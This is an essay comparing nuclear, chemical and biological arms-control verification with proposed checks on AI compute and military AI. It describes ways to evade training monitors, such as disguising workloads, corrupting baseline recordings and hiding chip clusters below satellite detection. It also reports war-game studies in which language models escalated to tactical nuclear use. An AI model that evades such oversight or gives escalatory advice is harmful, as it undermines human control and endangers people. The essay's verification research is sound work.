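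The taboo against using nuclear weapons may even make them easier to keep. A government that says it would use them only in the most extreme emergency can present its arsenal as a safeguard, and voters who would be horrified by nuclear war have mostly tolerated deterrence.

### What the pair predicts

The two histories suggest that states can more easily renounce a capability when it is less decisive. Devereaux thinks a weapon can be banned only once it is no longer useful to the great powers, which may then enforce the ban on everyone else. Trabucco likewise finds that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. If they are right, the most powerful uses of AI would be the hardest to give up. States might renounce an AI weapon that does little more than existing weapons, but not a system that could find every enemy submarine.

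Two cases are weak evidence for a rule, and there are exceptions. In 1922 the leading naval powers agreed to limit their battleships, which most admirals considered the most important weapons in the world, to avoid a ruinous building race. The limits lasted until Japan abandoned them in the 1930s. South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan returned the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia in the 1990s. Ukraine received written assurances about its borders in exchange. Russia's later invasions of Ukraine will make other countries more reluctant to accept such a bargain.

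Limits on missile defence are the most relevant exception, because a shield that worked could be decisive. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build almost no defences against each other's long-range missiles. They agreed partly because the interceptors of the time were poor, and the United States closed its only site within months of completing it. Both governments also expected that if one made a serious attempt to build a shield, the other would add missiles until the shield failed. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles is harder to dismiss, because both sides destroyed weapons that worked. They could give them up because they still had other missiles that could reach the same targets.

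These agreements had the practical advantages of involving only two countries and applying in peacetime. Each side also feared what the other would do with the weapon more than it hoped to gain from having it. That balance can change. The United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002, when Russia was weak and American officials wanted defences against smaller nuclear powers. States can therefore limit a potentially decisive capability, but a limit is most attractive while neither side expects to get the capability first.

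## How compliance can be checked

A state that accepts a limit has to worry that its rival will sign the agreement and then cheat. In 1946 the United States proposed to address this by taking dangerous atomic work away from national governments.

### The Baruch Plan

The proposal began as a report to the State Department by consultants under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the Los Alamos laboratory. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that the consultants did not think inspections would be enough. They wanted a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. The authority would spread the plants among many countries, so that no country would gain a great advantage by seizing those on its own soil if the arrangement broke down.

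Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the American plan, left mining and refining to private industry and added harsh penalties for violators. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he explained that international control would simplify inspection. If only the international Authority could lawfully do dangerous work, inspectors would not have to judge the purpose of anyone else's plant, because its existence would be "an unambiguous danger signal".

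The order of the steps was much harder to agree on. The Authority would start by collecting complete information on the world's uranium and thorium, which meant surveying Soviet deposits. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the whole system was working. Baruch thought this reasonable, since a country giving up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it". Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could learn what the Soviet Union had and then abandon the process without losing much. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, made the same criticism at the time. He said the United States was asking the Soviet Union "to reveal her only two cards immediately", meaning the secrecy of its atomic research and of its uranium supplies.

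The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Every state would destroy its atomic bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, though only the United States had any, and each government would punish its own violators.

Baruch spent much of the summer on a different dispute, trying to stop the five permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing the punishment of violators. Wallace and others pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the other members would be free to respond as they liked, even by going to war. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect killed it.

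Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb, and the Soviet side put atomic energy last on a long agenda at talks in Moscow in December 1945, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Many American officials wanted the bomb to offset the Soviet army and expected to keep their monopoly for years. A deeper obstacle was that inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have opened a closed country to foreigners, which Stalin saw as a grave threat.

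According to Hatz, a few writers on AI have revived the idea of international control. Future leaders may not share Stalin's attitude, but any agreement on AI would have to settle who reveals what first.

### Accounting for nuclear material

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification that writers on AI often mix up. IAEA safeguards check that a country's civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. Arms control verification lets rivals check that each is keeping to the limits they agreed.

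Nuclear safeguards consist largely of accounting for nuclear material. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Inspectors try to detect the loss of one significant quantity before anyone could turn it into a weapon, which means within about a month for unirradiated plutonium.

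Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships out 280. Its books should show 120 kilograms. If inspectors weigh and sample the stock and find 117, the missing 3 kilograms are "material unaccounted for". The plutonium may be stuck in the pipes, the scales may be slightly off, or someone may have stolen it. Inspectors compare the gap with the error they expect from their instruments. They also check seals and camera recordings to see whether anyone has moved the containers since the last inspection.

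The method works less well in large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1 percent, the error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Accounting also cannot detect material that a government never declared. Iraq passed its IAEA inspections in the 1980s while running a secret enrichment programme elsewhere. In response, the IAEA drew up an additional agreement in 1997. States that accept it let inspectors visit more places, swab surfaces and test for traces of nuclear material.

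### Counting missiles

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is the best example of rivals inspecting each other. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bases. Inspectors visited the bases to confirm the lists, then watched the destruction of 2,692 missiles, which took until 1991.

Each side could also make surprise visits, 20 a year at first and 10 a year by the end. A team gave at least 16 hours' notice of its arrival but named the base only after landing. The hosts then had nine hours to take the team there, which left them little time to hide missiles more than 16 metres long.

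The hardest task was telling the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors used neutron detectors to distinguish them, since the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, and they gave off different patterns of radiation. *If you can't trust, then verify*, a post on LessWrong, adds that American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did similar work in Utah. Inspectors could use these checks to find out whether a banned missile was present while learning little else about the missiles.

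The right to inspect under the INF Treaty lasted 13 years and ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and neither side still had the right to send inspectors who could settle the dispute. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

### Three inspections or seven

Governments can also disagree about how many inspections are enough. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) reports that Khrushchev offered three visits a year and the United States wanted seven.

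Neither figure, three inspections or seven, came from seismology. Suppose there were 100 suspicious tremors in a year and ten of them were secret tests. Inspectors who visited three at random would have a 27 percent chance of finding at least one test, and inspectors who visited seven would have a 53 percent chance. If there were only one secret test, the chances would be 3 and 7 percent. Whether any of these chances is high enough is a political judgment about how much a few secret tests would help the cheating country and how much exposure would hurt it. Khrushchev also had to consider what else inspectors might see on each visit.

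The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on how many on-site inspections to allow. The treaty they signed in the summer of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, the only kind that required such inspections.

The number of inspection visits is an incomplete measure of how strict a treaty is. Seven brief visits to places the host has chosen might reveal less than three with full access. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) try to compare how intensively arms control treaties are verified, reasoning that some tools are much stronger than others.

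### Inspecting the chemical industry

Chemical inspectors, unlike missile inspectors, have to check factories that mostly make ordinary products. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this by sorting chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers agents such as sarin and mustard gas, which have almost no peaceful use. Each member may hold at most one tonne of these in total, for purposes such as medical research. Schedule 2 includes chemicals with some commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, which is used in ink and can be turned into mustard gas in one step. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene.

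A company that makes more than one tonne of thiodiglycol a year must report this to its government, which declares the plant to the OPCW. Above ten tonnes, the plant is open to routine inspection at 48 hours' notice. Inspectors compare the plant's records with its equipment and stocks, and may take samples to check that the plant is not making Schedule 1 chemicals. The thresholds for phosgene are 30 and 200 tonnes, because so many factories handle it.

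The lists help inspectors decide where to look, but the Convention bans any toxic chemical that someone makes or holds for use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. Otherwise, a chemist could invent a new nerve agent and make it legally.

If one member suspects another of cheating, it can request a challenge inspection of any site in the other's territory. The suspect has no right to refuse, though it may cover equipment or papers unrelated to the accusation. No government has ever requested one (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). A government that accuses another and finds nothing looks foolish, may reveal how its spies work, and invites a challenge in return. After the Salisbury poisoning in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to identify the nerve agent but did not demand an inspection in Russia. The threat of an inspection may still deter some cheating, but nobody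 knows how well it would work.

### A ban without inspectors

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention cannot send inspectors to a country they suspect of cheating. They can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Soon after signing the convention, the Soviet government set up a network of institutes and factories that did real pharmaceutical work as cover for developing weapons. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

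Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme but learned its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Negotiators then spent years drafting an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose secrets of drug companies and American biological defence.

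Inspectors might not have found the programme quickly anyway. A fermenter for vaccines looks much like a fermenter for anthrax, and a government can destroy a small stock of germs within hours and grow it again later. AI resembles biological weapons more than missiles in these respects.

### Finding the chips

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to check both that declared chips are used as their owners say and that nobody has a large number of undeclared chips.

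Chips are in one way easier to account for than plutonium, because each chip is a separate object, while plutonium can get lost in a plant's pipes. Inspectors can also measure a data centre's electricity use, but they cannot count algorithms or copies of a model's weights.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather follow chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. New chips are fairly easy to follow because so few factories can make them. Chips already in circulation are harder to follow, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think enforcement would fail first at finding hidden ones. Public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, though knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Further work could probably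 trace many of the other 4.5 million to their owners, but around a million might remain unaccounted for.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough to run about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The table shows how long hidden clusters of different sizes would take to reach three possible limits on the number of operations in a training run, assuming each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second.

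| Hidden cluster, in H100 equivalents | What an outsider might see | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 100,000 | A very large site, hard to conceal | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | Unusual cooling plant | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 100 | A container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |

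Published proposals set limits that differ by a factor of a thousand. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) at 10²⁵, and two other proposals at 10²⁷. A cluster small enough to escape satellites would take years to exceed the highest limit, but 1,000 hidden chips could exceed the lowest in a month. Choosing a limit, like deciding on test-ban inspections in 1963, is partly a judgment about how much risk to accept.

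Inspection also gets harder over time. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability, so a limit on operations has to keep falling to prevent the same danger. Each reduction brings more small sites under the rule, and several sites could share one training run over the internet.

### Checking what known chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can ask the operator for a log of everything the chips have done. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting". Inspectors rerun a sample of the logged work to check whether it gives the results the operator reported, then add up the chip-hours to see whether enough are unaccounted for to allow a forbidden training run.

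The calculation is similar to the one for the plutonium plant. At the speed assumed above, a data centre with 100,000 H100s can perform about 10²⁶ operations in a month. If inspectors cannot account for 5 percent of them, about 5 × 10²⁴ operations are missing each month. One month's missing operations would be five times the lowest limit, but it would take 16 years for them to add up to the highest.

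Sensors could narrow the gap. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded its current for five seconds at a time. Training a model repeatedly updates its weights, which leaves a distinctive pattern in the current. Software could distinguish training from ordinary use of a model, and from work unrelated to AI, with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not encountered before. They then tried four ways of disguising training. One made the software much less accurate until they added a second test. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so the check could hinder cheating even if it sometimes failed to detect it.

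Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried the opposite approach, also on one chip. His software learned only what permitted work looks like and raised an alarm at anything else. It detected all 188 bursts of training he had hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the operator corrupts that recording, the monitor can miss forbidden training with no sign that anything is wrong.

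One false alarm every 8.8 hours is excellent for a single chip, but a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips triggering alarms at the same time, which should happen during a large training run. Nobody has yet shown that this works in a real data centre.

Other methods have different blind spots.

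| Method | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|--|--|--|
| Visits by inspectors | Chips missing from a declared site | Chips nobody declared, and anything that happens between visits |
| Rerunning logged work | False entries in the log | Work the operator left out, unless chip-hours are also missing |
| Power sensors | Undeclared training on a monitored chip | What the training is for |
| Recording a cluster's data traffic | Work the operator did not declare | Undeclared clusters |
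| Security features inside chips | False reports of a chip's location or work | Tampering by a state able to break the chip's security |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Nothing, but they make large training runs impractical | Small experiments within a group |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspector visits as ready for use now, although they need many staff. Most technical methods need years of development. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes how to record a cluster's traffic without a processor that both sides trust, but does not cover how to find hidden clusters.

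None of these methods reveals the purpose of a computation, because chips do much the same work whether a model is helping to repair a security flaw or exploit one. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors can settle disputes with a physical measurement, such as a neutron count, but that no measurement yet shows what harm an AI system might do. An agreement could require tests of a finished model, but inspectors would have to confirm that the model they tested was the one in use and that the tests measured the right thing.

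### Checking research

Limits on research would be even harder to check than limits on training. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips to work out about half of the new methods behind two leading models of 2024, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Inspectors could not find every group of eight chips. Some methods, though, can be shown to work only in large experiments, which are easier to detect.

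Scher lists 28 ways to check such limits, and many of them concern people. He estimates that the number of researchers who could advance the most capable AI is probably in the tens of thousands, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Chemical weapons inspectors already have the right to interview staff. Governments could also pay informants. The American financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010.

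Pasechnik's defection shows how much one insider can reveal, but it came some 16 years after the Soviet programme began. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower schemes could start soon and cost little, but that their success depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are. Such schemes are likely to become less effective as AI systems take over more of the research, because a secret project will need fewer people and so fewer will be able to expose it.

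### What inspections give away

Daley takes one of his main warnings from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures a rival also shows it where to strike. If the United States reassured China about its computing power by listing its data centres, China's armed forces would also learn which buildings to hit. An accurate count of chips could also give a rival a motive for preventive war if it showed that the rival was falling behind.

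Inspections can also expose commercial and military secrets, for example through the power readings that reveal training. Gargiulo and Kulp mention earlier work in which researchers used physical signals from chips to reconstruct a neural network's design and even its weights. Daley expects better AI to increase this risk because, besides helping inspectors detect cheating, it will help them infer things the host never meant to reveal. A government might agree to share readings that seem harmless and find a year later that they expose secrets.

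Chemical inspectors can partly protect a company's secrets. When they analyse samples at a factory, they can set their equipment to report only chemicals relevant to the Convention, so that it does not reveal the company's other products. An article in Lawfare suggests a similar approach for AI, using cryptography. One side would run an agreed program on its secret data, and the other would see only the answer, with proof that the program had run correctly. But both sides would have to trust the machine that ran it, and China and the United States might each suspect hidden flaws in chips the other had designed. Scher and Thiergart call for data centres that both sides trust, and admit that this would be difficult. Cryptography also can't hide the location of a building that inspectors have to visit.

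The leading country has more to lose from these disclosures than its rivals do. Daley thinks the United States and China might accept limited monitoring, such as advance notice of large training runs, if each feared being surprised more than it valued secrecy. But a country that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to warn its rivals.

Panda and McKeon argue that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, but that experts should still prepare the methods before governments want them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that a system to check AI on a large scale may take a few years of intense work. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists set a precedent for such early work by measuring underground nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to see whether their instruments agreed. A treaty limiting the size of these explosions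 had been awaiting ratification since 1974, partly because the two governments disagreed about how to measure them. It came into force in 1990.

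## Which military uses of AI could be limited

A limit on military AI can be checked only if it says clearly what it forbids. The rule "no gas" was clear enough for chemical weapons, but Scharre and Lamberth concede that "no AI" would not be, because AI is a general-purpose technology and people disagree about which software counts as AI. Armed forces also use it to predict engine failures, sort photographs and speed up office work, and a ban would have to cover or exempt each of these uses. Governments could no more promise to fight without AI than those of the late nineteenth century could have promised to fight without industry.

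Governments of that period did, however, try to limit particular weapons that industry had produced. Engines had made submarines and aircraft practical, and chemistry had led to exploding bullets and poison gas. Some of the rules failed, but submarines were easy to identify, and no rule had to restrict civilian engines. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the failures to how the weapons worked in war. A later ban, the 1995 prohibition on lasers meant to blind people permanently, has succeeded. It still allows lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily and civilian lasers such as barcode scanners. Scharre and Lamberth recommend basing rules for new technologies on a weapon's purpose, as the laser ban does, because technical details change.

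This answers the objection about defining a limit, but verifying compliance is harder. A blinding laser is a separate device from a barcode scanner, whereas the same AI model may be able to count both wheat fields and missile trucks.

### Five uses compared

The table applies Scharre and Lamberth's tests of desirability and feasibility to five military uses of AI. The scores are rough judgments. A limit is most likely to succeed when the use has little military value, people find it horrifying, the limit is clearly defined, violations are easy to detect and few states have to agree.

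| Use | Military value | Perceived horror | Clarity of the line | Ability to verify | States needed |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| AI authority over nuclear launch | Low for most | Very high | High | Very low | Nine |
| Weapons that choose human targets unaided | High | High | Medium | Low | Dozens |
| AI support for targeting | Very high | Low, but rising | Low | Very low | Dozens |
| AI cyberattack on nuclear command systems | High for a first strike, otherwise low | High among experts, low among the public | Medium | Very low | Few now, more later |
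| Training much stronger models | Possibly decisive | Disputed | High for computing power, low for research | Medium | Two at first |

### Launching nuclear weapons

A country with submarines at sea gains little by giving AI authority over nuclear launch, because it can wait for a human order and still retaliate. The public also finds the idea very frightening. A ban would be fairly clear, since a person either gives the order or does not, and it would need to bind only the nine governments that have nuclear weapons. But it would be hard to verify. Scharre and Lamberth expect that an adversary could not observe what AI does inside a nuclear command system, and the owner could change the software as soon as an inspector left.

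Seven of the nine nuclear states have promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Saltini and Pan, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, 2024). The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the other pledges. The United States, Britain and France made a joint commitment in August 2022, and the Trump administration repeated the American commitment in May 2026. Russia said in a 2026 report that human judgment plays a decisive role. India stated in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would stay under human control, and Pakistan has urged every nuclear state to endorse the principle. Israel and North Korea have made no such pledge.

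The wording matters because AI could influence a launch long before anyone gives the order. The 2022 commitment covers actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision, which should include the warnings that reach a president. The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision itself. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) finds that China has since returned to a vaguer promise of human control over "relevant weapon systems", and that its definition of human control remains unclear. Russia opposes including the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not define it.

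Military use of AI is moving ahead of these definitions. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to its mission of interpreting large amounts of data. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quoted him in a July speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Kimball's later editorial, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), calls for a formal commitment by the main nuclear states and for talks on automatic "firebreaks" to stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation.

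AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) considers such pledges largely symbolic. It argues that Biden and Xi agreed so easily because no leader would ever hand over the most important decision of their life. A study of more than 9,000 AI projects on which the Chinese military invited bids found none for making nuclear decisions. The essay argues for limiting hypersonic missiles instead, because they can manoeuvre around sensors and cut a leader's time to respond from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. That is a good reason to go beyond the pledges, but a promise that is easy to make can still be useful, as the 1899 promise on gas shells was to later governments.

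Leaders may also find automation more tempting than the essay suggests. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, imagine that Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on any NATO country that comes to its aid. Such a threat is normally hard to believe, because NATO could retaliate and a Russian leader would have good reason to back out. A machine that launched the attack automatically would make the threat more believable by removing that choice. Russia would be using the machine to protect a conquest, whereas the Soviet Dead Hand was meant to ensure retaliation after a nuclear strike.

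Schwartz and Horowitz put the scenario to British members of parliament and to the public. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes the public sample of 800 people, recruited in September 2023. About half read about an automated threat and the rest about an ordinary one. Those who read about the automated threat found it more credible and were more willing to back down. But survey respondents accept the scenario they are given, while a real government would ask whether the machine existed and whether Moscow could quietly switch it off. The secrecy that makes a ban hard to verify also makes this threat hard to prove, so to convince NATO, Russia would have to reveal a good deal about the system and openly break its own pledge.

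### Language models in simulated crises

A ban on AI launch authority would not stop a leader from asking an AI system for advice. Kenneth Payne of King's College London told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026), but strategists already use such systems to shape their discussions.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), Payne had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve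 of the games had a deadline.

In 95 percent of the games, both sides sent nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's play most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. After a nuclear move, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

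Two reports give the 95 percent figure different meanings. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* applies it to models "threatening nuclear strikes", while Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* applies it to games in which at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, which happened in 20 of 21. Both can be true, since Payne's percentages for each model count the two sides separately. Neither means that the models usually chose all-out nuclear war, which happened in three games.

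The LessWrong post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that two of those three wars were accidents imposed by the simulation. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming up to three steps more violent, never milder, and this happened 46 times. Payne's paper reports that GPT-5.2 did not choose either of its two all-out wars, yet elsewhere counts them as a sign of its willingness to go that far. The objection about accidents is strong for all-out war but weaker for tactical use, which was too common for accidents to explain. The post also objects that aggressive play tended to win, so the models may have been playing the game well rather than showing how they would advise a president. Language may also matter, since Payne ran every game in English and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) finds that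 some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

A larger test produced much less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8 and 23 percent of the time, depending on the model, and nearly all of these choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended actual use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers. The models were answering single questions, without an opponent to beat or a position to lose, which may explain much of the difference from Payne's games.

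Jensen and colleagues also found that a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when the country they were advising was North Korea. This might reflect sound strategy or a prejudice from the training data, and the test cannot distinguish between them. Advice that can change when someone asks again is a poor basis for a decision about nuclear war, and a leader who asked only once would not see the inconsistency.

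A useful limit would therefore have to cover AI's advice as well as the order, but it is much less clear where to draw the line on advice. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* predicts that AI will mainly affect how people think about escalation and bargaining, which would be hard to regulate by treaty. Governments could still agree on narrower rules, such as requiring a separate sensor to confirm any AI-generated warning of an attack.

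### Nuclear treaties in 2026

Negotiators would start from a weak position. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. According to a paper by the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the main obstacles to extending it were Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's build-up. China has roughly 600 warheads and may have 1,500 by 2035. That May, the five-yearly review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document, even after its chair cut the draft to the treaty's most basic principles.

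Perry World House thinks that limits on AI in nuclear forces may be easier to agree on than limits on the weapons themselves. Armies adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement would not go out of date as fast as the models do. Companies also publish some of their testing methods, which gives negotiators standards to refer to without exposing secret programmes. The war in Ukraine and the rivalry with China would hinder an agreement on AI too. But a promise about AI would not require anyone to give up a warhead, and three nuclear powers could make it without first agreeing on how many warheads each should have.

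### Weapons that choose human targets

Autonomous weapons are much more valuable to armies than AI launch authority. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that can pick its own target does not need the link. Many people find it repugnant for a machine to decide whom to kill, and more than 100 states want a new law on autonomous weapons.

The line between human-controlled and autonomous weapons is harder to draw than campaigners sometimes suggest. American policy distinguishes a human "in the loop", who has to approve each target, from one "on the loop", who can only step in to stop an attack. A soldier who approves a hundred targets an hour is formally in the loop but may be deciding very little. Some weapons, such as ships' defences against missiles, already fire by themselves, so a workable rule would probably cover only attacks on people. Compliance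 would be hard to verify because a software update could turn a permitted drone into a forbidden one overnight. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms of small drones could ban every armed drone below a certain size, whatever its software. Inspectors could see whether a state was complying, but armies would have to give up one of the most useful weapons in the war in Ukraine.

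In November 2026, diplomats met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that contains the ban on blinding lasers. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. A large majority wanted talks on a binding treaty, but the convention works by consensus among its 128 members. On 21 November, after an all-night session, the conference agreed only to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may have no legal force. The Guardian blamed Russian objections, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blames both the United States and Russia. The talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *You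 cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026).

Governments that want to limit autonomous weapons could negotiate a separate treaty without the major military powers, as others did for land mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty might make autonomous weapons less acceptable. But the land-mine treaty has since lost members that feared a Russian invasion, and autonomous drones look more useful than mines did.

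### AI support for targeting

In most armies, AI does more to find targets than to attack them. It compares satellite images, intercepted messages and drone video, and suggests what to hit. In the table, this has the highest military value of any existing use. It causes less public alarm than an autonomous weapon because a person approves the strike. It also has no obvious boundary. A program that sorts photographs becomes targeting support as soon as someone uses its output to plan an attack, and nobody outside the headquarters can see that happen.

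The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 showed how important this use has become. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran, while AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat". American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, by AI Frontiers' count. Iran also used AI to track and aim at targets ranging from tankers to American helicopters.

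Much of the American work went through Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that helps analysts find and select targets. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The total alone does not show whether people checked the targets properly, because the time available for each depends on how many people were checking. One officer checking 1,000 targets in that time would have about 86 seconds for each, while fifty teams working in parallel would have more than an hour.

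One American strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. The strike, the deaths and the military's general use of AI are established, but it is still unclear whether Maven proposed the school as a target or wrongly described the building.

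If the reports of outdated intelligence are right, a rule requiring human approval would not have saved the children, because a person who approves a target from an old photograph makes the same mistake as the machine. More practically, an army could require recent images of every target, a separate check against lists of schools and hospitals, and a record of what the software recommended. It could adopt these rules without a treaty, and has some reason to, since a strike on the wrong building wastes a weapon and turns opinion against the war. A rival could hardly check whether the army followed them, but the rules would be worth having even if the rival did not follow them itself.

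### Cyberattack on nuclear command systems

An AI that could disable a rival's nuclear command system would be extremely valuable to a state planning a first strike. Other states would gain little from having one, because a frightened rival would be more likely to launch early. Strategists worry a great deal about this capability, but it has no visible victims and has never inspired a popular campaign.

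A ban on using AI to break into nuclear command networks would be hard to apply, because some of the same satellites and radio links also carry orders to conventional forces, which are ordinary targets in a war. A spy who wants only to read messages also enters a network in much the same way as a saboteur. A rule against attacking these systems by any means would probably work better, because nobody could tell from the damage whether a person or an AI had written the code.

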